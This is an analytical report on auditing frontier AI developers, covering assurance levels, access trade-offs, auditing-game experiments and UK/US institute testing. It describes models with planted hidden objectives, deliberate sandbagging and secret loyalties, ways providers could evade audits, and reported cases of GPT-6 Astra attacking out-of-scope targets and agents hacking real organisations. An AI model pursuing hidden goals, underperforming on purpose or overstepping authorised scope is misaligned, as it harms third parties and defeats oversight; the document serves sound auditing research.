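At AAL-1, auditors test one system through an interface. The company also gives them written statements, an organisation chart and a limited set of records about that system, and they take this material largely at face value. They can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, and glaring gaps between the company's policies and its documents. They might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that the system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. They can't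 say much about the company's other systems, and they would miss deliberate concealment. Some other professions wouldn't call a review this limited an audit.

At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They have grey-box access to key systems, samples of training logs and information on past incidents, and they interview staff in several departments. They also read the company's unredacted safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model they examine is the one customers get. They can therefore catch careless work and cherry-picked results, and confirm that the company followed its own procedure for a particular release. But they assume that the parts they sample are representative and that nobody is actively deceiving them.

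AAL-3 covers the whole company. Auditors have white-box access to every model, can examine any decision and can read internal communications about safety, which would answer the complaint that OpenAI's assessors can't see its Slack. Someone other than the company pays the auditors. The auditors have to trust that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on such an audit when the stakes are very high.

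AAL-4 drops the assumption that the company is honest. It borrows from arms control verification, and the proposal mentions a possible US-China agreement on AI safety as a use for it. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, chips produce proof of what they have run, and whistleblowers earn rewards for reporting hidden computing power. Auditors also destroy hardware samples to look for tampering. They could still miss a completely new method of evasion.

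In the earlier example of a developer with 20 training runs, an AAL-1 auditor would accept the developer's word that there were 20. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the list of runs with records of how the developer used its computing power, but the developer supplies those records too. At AAL-3, the accounting should be good enough to rule out a large undisclosed run, and at AAL-4 even a fairly small one.

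Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI because it matched the best practice of the time and was therefore already feasible. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, such as those whose best system in the past year was within three months of the state of the art. They thought AAL-3 was very difficult at best and AAL-4 was not yet feasible. Their recommendations therefore rest partly on what auditors can do, and they leave open whether AAL-2 is enough for the risks these companies create.

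Real arrangements won't always fit one level. METR's team at Anthropic can use internal systems much as employees do, which resembles AAL-3, but it can't see the models' architecture, which AAL-3 would surely require. A developer could advertise whichever feature sounds most impressive. The term "black-box" is also ambiguous, since AAL-1 includes logits, the raw scores behind a model's word probabilities, while Charnock and colleagues count these as grey-box access. A report should therefore list what the auditor could do, as well as any claimed level.

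### The case for limits, and the technical replies

Deeper access has its own risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, advises in its report on third-party assessments that assessors receive "only the minimum information necessary" and that developers protect their weights and training data. Trade secrets can also leak without theft. Word probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size, and an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry one's methods to another. Transcripts of a biology test might also contain hazardous details about a pathogen, and a list of a filter's weaknesses would help anyone trying to get past it. Charnock and colleagues, who discuss these risks, add that a malicious evaluator could use an unguarded model to carry out a cyberattack.

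Audits also take staff time to set up secure access, supervise the evaluators and answer their questions. The Forum points out that repeating a developer's tests can take a lot of time and computing power, and that few people understand both AI testing and a field such as biosecurity.

The rule of minimum information suits what the Forum calls confirmation, in which an assessor checks whether a developer ran its own tests properly, because the developer can list the prompts, scores and methods the assessor needs. It suits open-ended investigations less well, because nobody knows beforehand which records will matter. If the developer decides what information is necessary, it also limits which problems the assessor can find. The Forum concedes that documents show how a developer intended a system to work and may contain little about how it performs under stress. An auditor who wants to know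 how the system performs under stress will usually need more than documents.

Technical safeguards can remove much of the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues describe interfaces that would let auditors run their own white-box analyses while the weights stay on the developer's servers, or develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Such interfaces are hard to design because, although a small subset of a model's weights is probably harmless to share, some products of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the rest. Auditors and developers will sometimes disagree about a request, and Casper and colleagues think someone should adjudicate.

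The auditor can also work on site, in a secure room with the company's equipment. Before a merger, companies similarly use a "clean team" that studies confidential papers in a closed environment and stays out of decisions in which that knowledge would create a conflict. METR's embedded team already works under a similar rule. But an auditor who uses the developer's machines may reveal her tests to the developer. Brundage and colleagues want secure environments to protect the tests as well, because a developer that can see them can train its next model to pass them.

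A secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that keeps data private even during processing, could in principle hide the developer's weights from the auditor and the auditor's tests from the developer. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with PySyft, software by the nonprofit OpenMined, on Nvidia's H100 chips, though only with small systems that weren't in production. Everyone must still be online at once to use an enclave, and Charnock and colleagues expect that tools of this kind must become more efficient before developers can rely on them for large computations.

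None of this can erase what an auditor remembers. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may pose a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit from one another. That is a fair point, although they admit that developers may find it harder to hold auditors to the rules than their own staff. To reduce the demand on staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a dedicated liaison. They also infer that the benefits of deeper access may outweigh the drawbacks, because companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires. This is a weak argument, since a company that accepts limited access may have judged that the drawbacks of anything deeper would be too great.

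Casper and colleagues note that developers may also resist access because it could expose weak safeguards or poor performance. A secure room would not remove that concern. If a developer cites security when refusing a request that a secure room would make safe, outsiders have some reason to suspect another motive.

### Auditing without settled standards

In the autumn of 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had promised evaluators much deeper access, critics asked what this would achieve. Brookings raised the concern in *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed assessment system could protect AI companies more than people. *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations* (Aswad, 2026) questioned whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

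In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks that verification is a worthwhile aim but that talk of it has come too early. Ajeya Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, but she writes in a personal capacity. Her concern is the risk that humanity loses control of AI. Companies' claims about that risk are too vague to verify or disprove, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

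She would rather have outside investigators work like scientists, who propose hypotheses about risk, look for creative ways to test them and publish as much of the evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work. Independent scientists, who have less to gain from rapid progress than company employees do, could join the debate about standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, which would make it harder for a developer to get away with hiring a friendly one.

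Other sources support her premise. Evaluators who spoke to NPR doubted that test results reveal much about a model outside the test settings, and one thought that evaluations become less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Even the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that capability evaluations lack technical standards, which makes their results hard to compare.

The lack of a general standard for safe AI limits audits of some claims more than others. To assess a developer's claim that its model is unlikely to pursue harmful goals, an auditor would need to know how unlikely, over what period and by what measure, and nobody can yet specify these. If the developer claims instead that its monitor checks every action its agents take on internal servers, the auditor can compare the monitor's logs with the servers' own records. That audit can support a firm conclusion without a general standard,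 but the public can't learn from it whether the monitor is good enough.

A higher AI Assurance Level (AAL) gives more confidence that a conclusion is true, but it doesn't make the conclusion more useful. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a company ran a test correctly, even if the test measures nothing of interest. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors judge a company against its own safety policies, the law and industry best practice, so that audits can start before a full standard exists. Auditors would catch a company that breaks its promises, but a company that had promised very little might pass.

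Cotra's alternative also has limits. She wants competitors to learn enough to copy one another's safety methods, but developers may regard some of those methods as trade secrets. Some evidence is also too dangerous to publish, and she accepts that evaluators will have to redact some material. METR published an account of its methods with its report on the Hugging Face break-in, but not its prompts or code.

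Publication also doesn't correct a biased selection. If a developer picks 5 of its 20 training runs and an evaluator publishes every transcript from them, readers can check her interpretation of those 5, but learning about the other 15 still requires access to the developer's records.

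## Controlled experiments: what auditors find with more and with less access

To measure how much an auditor gains from deeper access, researchers need to know what she should have found. They therefore plant a fault in a model and challenge auditors to find it without telling them what it is, an exercise they call an auditing game. The results support the case for white-box access less clearly than its advocates might have hoped.

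### One model with a hidden objective

The best-known game comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four human teams a model with a secret aim. The aim was to exploit the biases of reward models, whether or not this helped the user. Developers often use reward models in place of human raters to score a language model's responses during training. In one conversation from a later replication, the assistant explains photosynthesis and then, unprompted, recommends two documentaries.

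*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's three stages of training. The model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. Marks and colleagues then trained it to exploit most of these biases but held a few back, to test whether it would learn a general objective or only the specific biases it was trained to exploit. Finally, they trained it to resist attempts to make it reveal the objective. In the replication, the model also exploited the held-back biases, so it had apparently learned the general objective.

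*AuditBench*, a later and much larger study by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), reports that three of the four teams detected the objective. Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of skill or luck, so it is more useful to look at which techniques worked and what each required.

Two of the techniques needed neither the weights nor the training data. An auditor can have the model write the user's next message, or have it continue a text that describes the assistant in the third person, though an ordinary chat window allows neither. A model that conceals its aim when it speaks as the assistant may reveal something about it in another role. In the original game, the first technique revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples and the second in 11.4%. An auditor who drew 20 samples would have a 21% chance of seeing at least one revealing answer with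 the first technique and a 91% chance with the second.

Other techniques required deeper access. A sparse autoencoder breaks a model's activations down into features that a person may be able to interpret, so the auditor needs to see the activations. The one in the original game was also trained using the synthetic documents, so an outsider with only the model's weights couldn't have built the same tool. Searching the training data directly is simpler, but the developer has to share the data.

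The replication used a different base model and a simpler form of training, and both black-box tricks failed almost completely. A standard autoencoder that had not been trained on the documents still picked out a feature that became active when the model exploited a bias. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't ask a team to audit the replica, so they don't know whether auditors would have made use of this feature. An auditor who relies on the black-box tricks can't tell from the outside whether her model is like the original, where they work about one time in nine, or like the replica, where they hardly ever work.

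People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaces them with an AI investigator that can start afresh each time. Working alone, the investigator found the hidden objective in only 13% of attempts, and it tended to fixate on early hypotheses. Pooling the findings of many investigators run in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search of the training data were key to these successes. However, Anthropic had used the same game to develop the investigator, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar model. It also sometimes lost track during long investigations in ways that a person wouldn't, so it is an imperfect guide to what human auditors need.

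### Fifty-six models and an AI auditor

AuditBench repeats the exercise with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, invented citations and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Sheshadri and colleagues trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of teaching the behaviour with two ways of training the model not to confess to it. Their AI investigator could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups and had an extra tool in 12 of them. It investigated every model 16 times in each set-up, for a total of more than 11,000 investigations. Each investigation ended with ten guesses and counted as a success if any of them was right.

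| What the investigator had in addition to chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a second AI writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Sampling of the user's next message, with a second AI writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling (writing the start of the model's answer), with a second AI writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
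| Honesty steering (changing activations to make the model more honest) | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. When the investigator had to write its own prompts, it did no better with the same three techniques than with chat alone, so the help with writing prompts mattered more than the technique. The five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points.

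An auditor can do worse with more access, even though she can ignore any tool. The investigator often did ignore its tools, and it never used plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Trusting unreliable tools was a worse problem. Under honesty steering, models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted effort on these false leads. Sometimes it also had good evidence but didn't recognize what it meant. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, a strong hint, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

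When the investigator did follow up a clue, deeper access could make a large difference. The investigator identified one model's hostility to AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. But with two of the black-box tools, it succeeded in 15 of 16.

The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model available. A stronger model or a human expert might use the white-box tools more skilfully. But Sheshadri and colleagues found that raw white-box output was too long and noisy to use until they had filtered it in several stages, which they refined by trial and error on models whose faults they already knew. An outside evaluator with a week before a release has no time for that, so she could learn very little even if the developer granted her full white-box access.

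*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging about white-box access. It tests whether an AI auditor can work out something that a stronger model knows but keeps secret. Information from interpretability tools significantly improved the auditor's success on standard prompts. This result is compatible with AuditBench's, because the auditor without that information saw only a prompt and its response, while the AuditBench investigator could ask whatever it liked. White-box access helps an auditor more when it can't ask many questions.

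Access to training data may be more valuable than either kind of access to the model. Lamerton and Roger (2026) report in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that black-box audits of models that secretly favoured a politician found little when the auditor knew which politician, and nothing otherwise. They also report that an AI monitor flagged planted examples when it read samples of the training data.

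The success rates give a rough idea of how reassuring a clean audit should be. Suppose the probability that a model has a hidden behaviour is 30%, the same prior as in the example of the 20 training runs. If the auditor finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that probability to 15%. On the hardest group of models in AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was only 22%, and at that rate a clean result would lower it only to 25%.

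Even these figures overstate how well the investigator would do in a real audit. It knew that every model had a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses did not count against it if the tenth was right. A real company would not give access again to an auditor who published ten accusations against it, nine of them false.

### Models that hide what they can do

When a model scores badly on a test of dangerous abilities, the auditor needs to know whether the score reflects everything the model can do. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt and Roger (2024) hid some abilities of language models and then tried to recover them. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered abilities that simple prompting would miss. Greenblatt and Roger expect fine-tuning to be less reliable when good demonstrations aren't available, for example because the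 model is better at the task than any person who could demonstrate it. This limitation matters because people would especially want to test a model with superhuman abilities properly.

Britain's AI Security Institute has since run a harder version, in which auditors also had to avoid flagging normal models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team of three or four people examined five models, two of which deliberately underperformed. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging all three normal models. The team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to fine-tune the models. It caught the underperformer it had missed but still classified only two of the five correctly, which is worse than chance.

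The team had some access to the models' internals from the start. This was more promising than black-box methods, which were largely ineffective, but it also produced false alarms. Fine-tuning was the most useful kind of access. It restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it sometimes also improved models that were not underperforming on purpose. An auditor with fine-tuning access can therefore say with some confidence what a model can do, but has much weaker grounds for saying that it was hiding anything. Knowing what the model can do may be enough to decide whether to release it. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the promising methods need more access than external evaluators often get, and argues that detection still matters because a model that underperforms on purpose may be deceptive in other ways.

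Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that they can't establish a detection rate from one team and a handful of models. They also cite evidence that leading models can behave differently when they are being evaluated, which is a particular problem for an auditor who can only prompt the model.

Auditors do much better when the model isn't trying to hide. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs on its own models before release. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and cleared both of the innocent ones. This was the easy case, because Anthropic hadn't trained the saboteurs to conceal what they were doing, and an audit that failed it would have been worth very little. The audit was also internal, so we can infer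 little from its success about what an outsider with a few days and a chat interface would catch.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Planted faults let researchers know the right answer in advance, but they may not resemble faults that arise by accident. They could be easier to find. Sheshadri and colleagues, who planted theirs through narrow fine-tuning, note that this method changes a small and interpretable part of a model, while a fault that emerged over the whole of training might be more diffuse. Planted faults could also be harder to find, because a team trying to fool auditors can train the model directly to conceal them. Taylor and colleagues think that a model that had to reason about when to underperform might reveal this in its reasoning. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so the success rates aren't reliable forecasts for real audits.

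One recent experiment partly answers this objection. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) look for hidden behaviours by measuring how easily a model learns them. The auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but lets only a small fraction of the trainable parameters change. A model that already has the behaviour in some circumstances should need less training to show it everywhere. The method fails if too few parameters can change, because no model learns anything, or if too many can, because every model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

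Kane and colleagues first tested fine-tuning on five models with planted behaviours, each paired with a control. Ten kinds of prompting attack, each with 100 responses per model, couldn't distinguish the models from their controls. After fine-tuning of 5% of the parameters, all five showed their hidden behaviour more strongly than the controls did. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they were built on, even though the training examples were related to the planted behaviours but didn't match them exactly. An auditor could therefore succeed with a roughly correct guess about the hidden behaviour.

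Kane and colleagues then turned to naturally arising behaviours. A large automated search by other researchers had found prompts that made one openly available model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, claim to have run code that it hadn't run, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane's team fine-tuned the model towards each of the three behaviours, again changing 5% of the trainable parameters. The false claims about code reached 64% of their level under full fine-tuning, and the other two behaviours stayed at zero. These results matched those of the search, and the team didn't need to find the prompts that trigger the behaviour.

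This is probably the best evidence so far that fine-tuning access can reveal something that prompting misses in a model nobody has tampered with. In practice, though, the auditor has to think of the behaviour before she can test for it, and she needs a comparison, either a similar model without the behaviour or other behaviours she is sure the model lacks. Kane and colleagues also haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit. If the method proves reliable, it would strengthen the case for the grey-box access that Charnock and colleagues put in their second level, since the auditor has to fine-tune the model but doesn't have to see its weights. Developers that already sell fine-tuning as a service could perhaps adapt that service for audits.

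### Whether the audited model is the one people use

In all these experiments, the auditors got the model they were supposed to get. The people who supplied it wanted a fair test, even when they had tried to make it hard, and no product launch depended on the result. The experiments show what auditors can find in the material they receive, but none tested a company with reasons to withhold a model, a training run or awkward records. The formal results on manipulated audits suggest that a developer with something to hide would choose carefully what to give auditors, so auditors of real companies could easily do worse.

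Researchers have looked more closely at one kind of dishonesty, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it claims to serve. They mostly consider companies that sell access to other developers' open models and could save money by secretly switching to a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists possible substitutes: a smaller model from the same family, a compressed version, a model from another family, or a fine-tuned variant. The fine-tuned variant is the most worrying for an audit, because a developer could show auditors a model with extra safety training and sell customers one without it.

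An auditor can send the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then compare the answers. But honest providers may run the same model with different settings, each of which slightly changes the answers, so a test sensitive enough to catch cheating may also flag honest providers.

*API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by looking for individual responses that are unusual for the advertised model at any temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's answers are. The evaluation covers 26 honest services, six substitute models and 143,955 responses. One audit takes 200 requests and a few minutes of computing, and costs less than 16 cents in fees.

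Suppose a provider secretly answers 10% of requests with a substitute model. About 20 of the auditor's 200 responses will come from the wrong model, but rival tests that allow for the same range of honest settings had no power to detect substitution at this rate.

A provider that expects a test can also behave well only while the test is running. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test meant to prevent this. It uses natural-looking questions and sends each prompt only once, so that the auditor's traffic resembles a customer's. The paper also cites earlier work in which providers evaded detection, for example by substituting another model only for randomly chosen requests. The test was tried on three major public services, against several kinds of model change, including fine-tuning.

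Such checks are harder to run on the companies that these audits mainly concern. The API-TAIL evaluation used Qwen and Gemma models, whose weights anyone can download and use to score the responses. Only Anthropic has Claude's weights, so an outsider has no trusted copy to compare with. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many verification methods assume privileged access that hosted services don't provide, and that checks that use only a model's output often perform poorly against realistic substitution.

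An auditor could save the model's answers during the audit and compare them with the public product's answers after release. But developers also change filters and instructions in between, often for good reasons, so she couldn't tell from a difference in the answers whether the model itself had changed. To find out, she would need to see which model the company's servers are running. Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to confirm this at their second assurance level, but an evaluator who loses access on release day can't.

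## Agreements with government institutes in the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests advanced AI models. Both began as AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit in November 2023. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and has since changed its name again. Unlike the European Commission, neither can compel a developer to hand over an unreleased model, so both have to negotiate for access.

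### From Bletchley to the first joint tests

The testing plan that governments and developers backed at Bletchley wasn't legally binding, and it didn't specify which models the institutes would get, for how long or with what kind of access.

In February 2024, AISI announced that it had begun testing models before release. In April, Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI their latest models in advance, and that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to pre-release access. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied that the company was working with the institute but that pre-release testing was hard to put into practice. Nick Clegg of Meta objected that companies couldn't satisfy separate testers in every country, and said that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute.

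Clark had a point, because testers need a nearly finished model, a secure way to use it and enough time before a launch date that may change. Clegg's objection is weaker, at least for these two institutes, because they had agreed that same April to test models jointly and share access to them.

AISI's announcement and Politico's report can both be true, since testing could begin with one cooperative developer. But outsiders couldn't check who had cooperated. When AISI published its first results in May 2024, it identified the models only by colours such as Red and Purple. Anonymity may have made developers more willing to take part, but it also kept customers from finding out whose model had done badly.

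Access improved over the rest of the year. Anthropic gave AISI an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute in August. The two institutes then jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. They published their findings about four weeks after the Claude release and two weeks after the o1 release. The developers could therefore act on the results before launch, but the public had to decide whether to trust the newly released models without those results.

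### What the institutes receive

The Trump administration kept the American institute but changed its emphasis. CAISI was to reach voluntary agreements with developers, test for risks to national security and assess "adversary" AI systems, according to Capacity Media's *Trump overhauls Biden-era AI Safety Institute to create new 'Innovation Centre'*. It renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the new emphasis. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while officials were increasingly alarmed by the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos, according to Insurance Journal's *Microsoft, Google and xAI to Give Government Early Access to AI Models* (2026).

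According to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the American agreements allow CAISI to test models before release, assess them afterwards and do other research on them. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Testing can take place in classified settings, and experts from across the government can take part. By the time of the announcement, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

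The announcement doesn't specify how long CAISI gets with a model, which models it has tested or whether a developer can object to publication. It mentions information-sharing but not staff interviews or access to internal records. These terms don't make clear whether CAISI could find out, for example, if a company's monitoring software had raised alarms in the previous month.

Later American commitments are even harder to assess. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*), but by September it still hadn't released the text (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Companies may be keeping every promise in the framework, but the public can't hold them to promises it hasn't seen.

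At least some developers have given AISI further access, beyond the model itself. In its 2025 account of its work with the two institutes, OpenAI said that it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards against biological misuse, versions of its models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models it uses to spot misuse. This lets testers see why a safeguard failed as well as that it did. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen vulnerability reports. AISI's post *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also covers a similar collaboration with Anthropic and calls both voluntary. It says the aims are to inform governments about risks and to help developers strengthen their systems.

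Other developers have made broader but vaguer offers. Google DeepMind (2025) promised AISI access to its proprietary models, data and ideas, along with joint reports and publications. Microsoft agreed in May 2026 to work with AISI on dangerous capabilities and tests of safeguards. In July 2026, AISI published early lessons from attacking leading companies' internal monitors, which customers never see.

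A developer has good reason to welcome an outsider who finds flaws and helps fix them, but a research partnership is not necessarily an audit. If Google DeepMind and AISI write a paper together, Google DeepMind has a say in its wording. An auditor's report is worth more to the public if the developer has no say in the wording.

Much of this access resembles AL1, the lowest level on the scale that Charnock and colleagues proposed, but AISI had much less time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 than AL1 calls for.

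### Claude Mythos Preview

AISI's cybersecurity tests show how much an institute can learn from this kind of access. In April 2026 it tested Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced on the 7th. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, the model had to find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks. No model could complete any of these tasks before April 2025.

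The harder kind of test simulated an attack on a whole company network. AISI divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that it would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished the whole attack in 3 of its 10 attempts. No earlier model had finished it. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps.

AISI needed many attempts and a lot of computing power to get this result. If the model's true success rate was 30%, a tester with time for two attempts would have had a 49% chance of seeing no successes, compared with 3% for a tester with time for ten. AISI also let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and the model was still improving as it approached that limit. A tester with a smaller budget could have truthfully reported that the model never completed the attack.

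AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended networks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The model failed a simulation that involved industrial equipment, but AISI didn't conclude that it was bad at attacking such equipment, because it got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first.

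These limits come from the test rather than from anything Anthropic is known to have withheld. But AISI's report doesn't say how long the institute had the model, whether the tests began before the announcement or whether Anthropic had removed any safeguards. If safeguards were still on, the results might understate the model's abilities.

### GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards

Before GPT-6 Astra's public release on 3 September 2026, OpenAI gave AISI a version with the classifiers that normally block cyberattacks switched off. AISI tested whether the model would attack targets without permission. The tests took place in a simulation, so the model couldn't harm anyone.

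Astra completed an attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It still occasionally did this after AISI rewrote the instructions to say explicitly what was in scope. Astra often asked for permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval even though it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. This means AISI could read at least some of Astra's reasoning, which gave AISI more information about the model's behaviour than the actions alone.

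Switching off the classifiers was essential, because otherwise AISI might have learned more about OpenAI's filter than about the model. But it also means the 29.2% figure doesn't apply to the product customers use, since OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block this behaviour.

OpenAI's own tests suggested the opposite. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI reported that Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra 0%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Both sets of figures could be accurate, because the tests differed. Someone who read only OpenAI's figures would have thought the problem was solved, but AISI's test gave good reason to doubt that. This is a strong argument for letting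 outsiders design their own tests instead of only checking the developer's.

AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may act more recklessly because nobody can get hurt, or more carefully because someone is probably watching. AISI thought it possible that Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but couldn't say how often. AISI also based the test on earlier incidents, and it acknowledged that nobody yet has a reliable way to find completely new kinds of failure.

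In December, AISI reported on GPT-6 Astra again, along with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested both on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and expected no model released in 2026 to get through it. GPT-6.2 Astra got through in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A model with a 75% success rate would have only about a 3% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row, so GPT-6.2 Astra is very reliable at this task.

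GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Twelve such runs would take about three weeks if done one after another. An institute with enough computing power can do several at once, but an evaluator with only a few days would struggle to watch a model fail, work out why and try again.

The safeguards were again off, and AISI listed many other limits. The network was small and had no human defenders, and AISI had switched off one of its security features for technical reasons. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The result is therefore better evidence of what the models can do inside a network than of whether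 they can break into one.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But AISI believed the models could probably do more than it had seen. The test is therefore strong evidence of the models' minimum capabilities, but much weaker evidence of the danger to a real company.

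Tests like these also carry risks. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine evaluations. It documented 19 such actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). A developer could reasonably cite this as a reason not to hand over a model without safeguards. The argument is weaker because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one of the developers' own tests. AISI has since tightened its security, and it ran the Zero Energy tests without internet access.

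### Refusals at a government's request

AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to job applicants, but it can't require developers to provide it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for a restricted group of partners without first giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that Anthropic had given similar American organisations access, and that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. British officials worried that American companies were becoming more protectionist. By late September, Anthropic had refused access twice within a month, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

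The reason may have been a White House request more than anything about the model. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. An official said the policy covered every new frontier model and aimed to secure American systems first. Anthropic said it was working with the government to widen access to Mythos 5.1 as quickly as possible. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its release that same month, which fits the stated policy only if the American tests were already complete.

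On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. Neither the companies nor a representative for Trump immediately confirmed this to Reuters (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI says that AISI later tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, which is consistent with a reversal.

A refusal like this is a warning sign only if developers with problems are more likely to refuse. If the White House would have made its request, and Anthropic would have complied, whatever the model was like, outsiders cannot learn anything about Mythos 5.1 from the refusal. But the public also loses the information that a British test would have provided, and a developer with a real problem could benefit from the same request because it would not have to invent an excuse for refusing.

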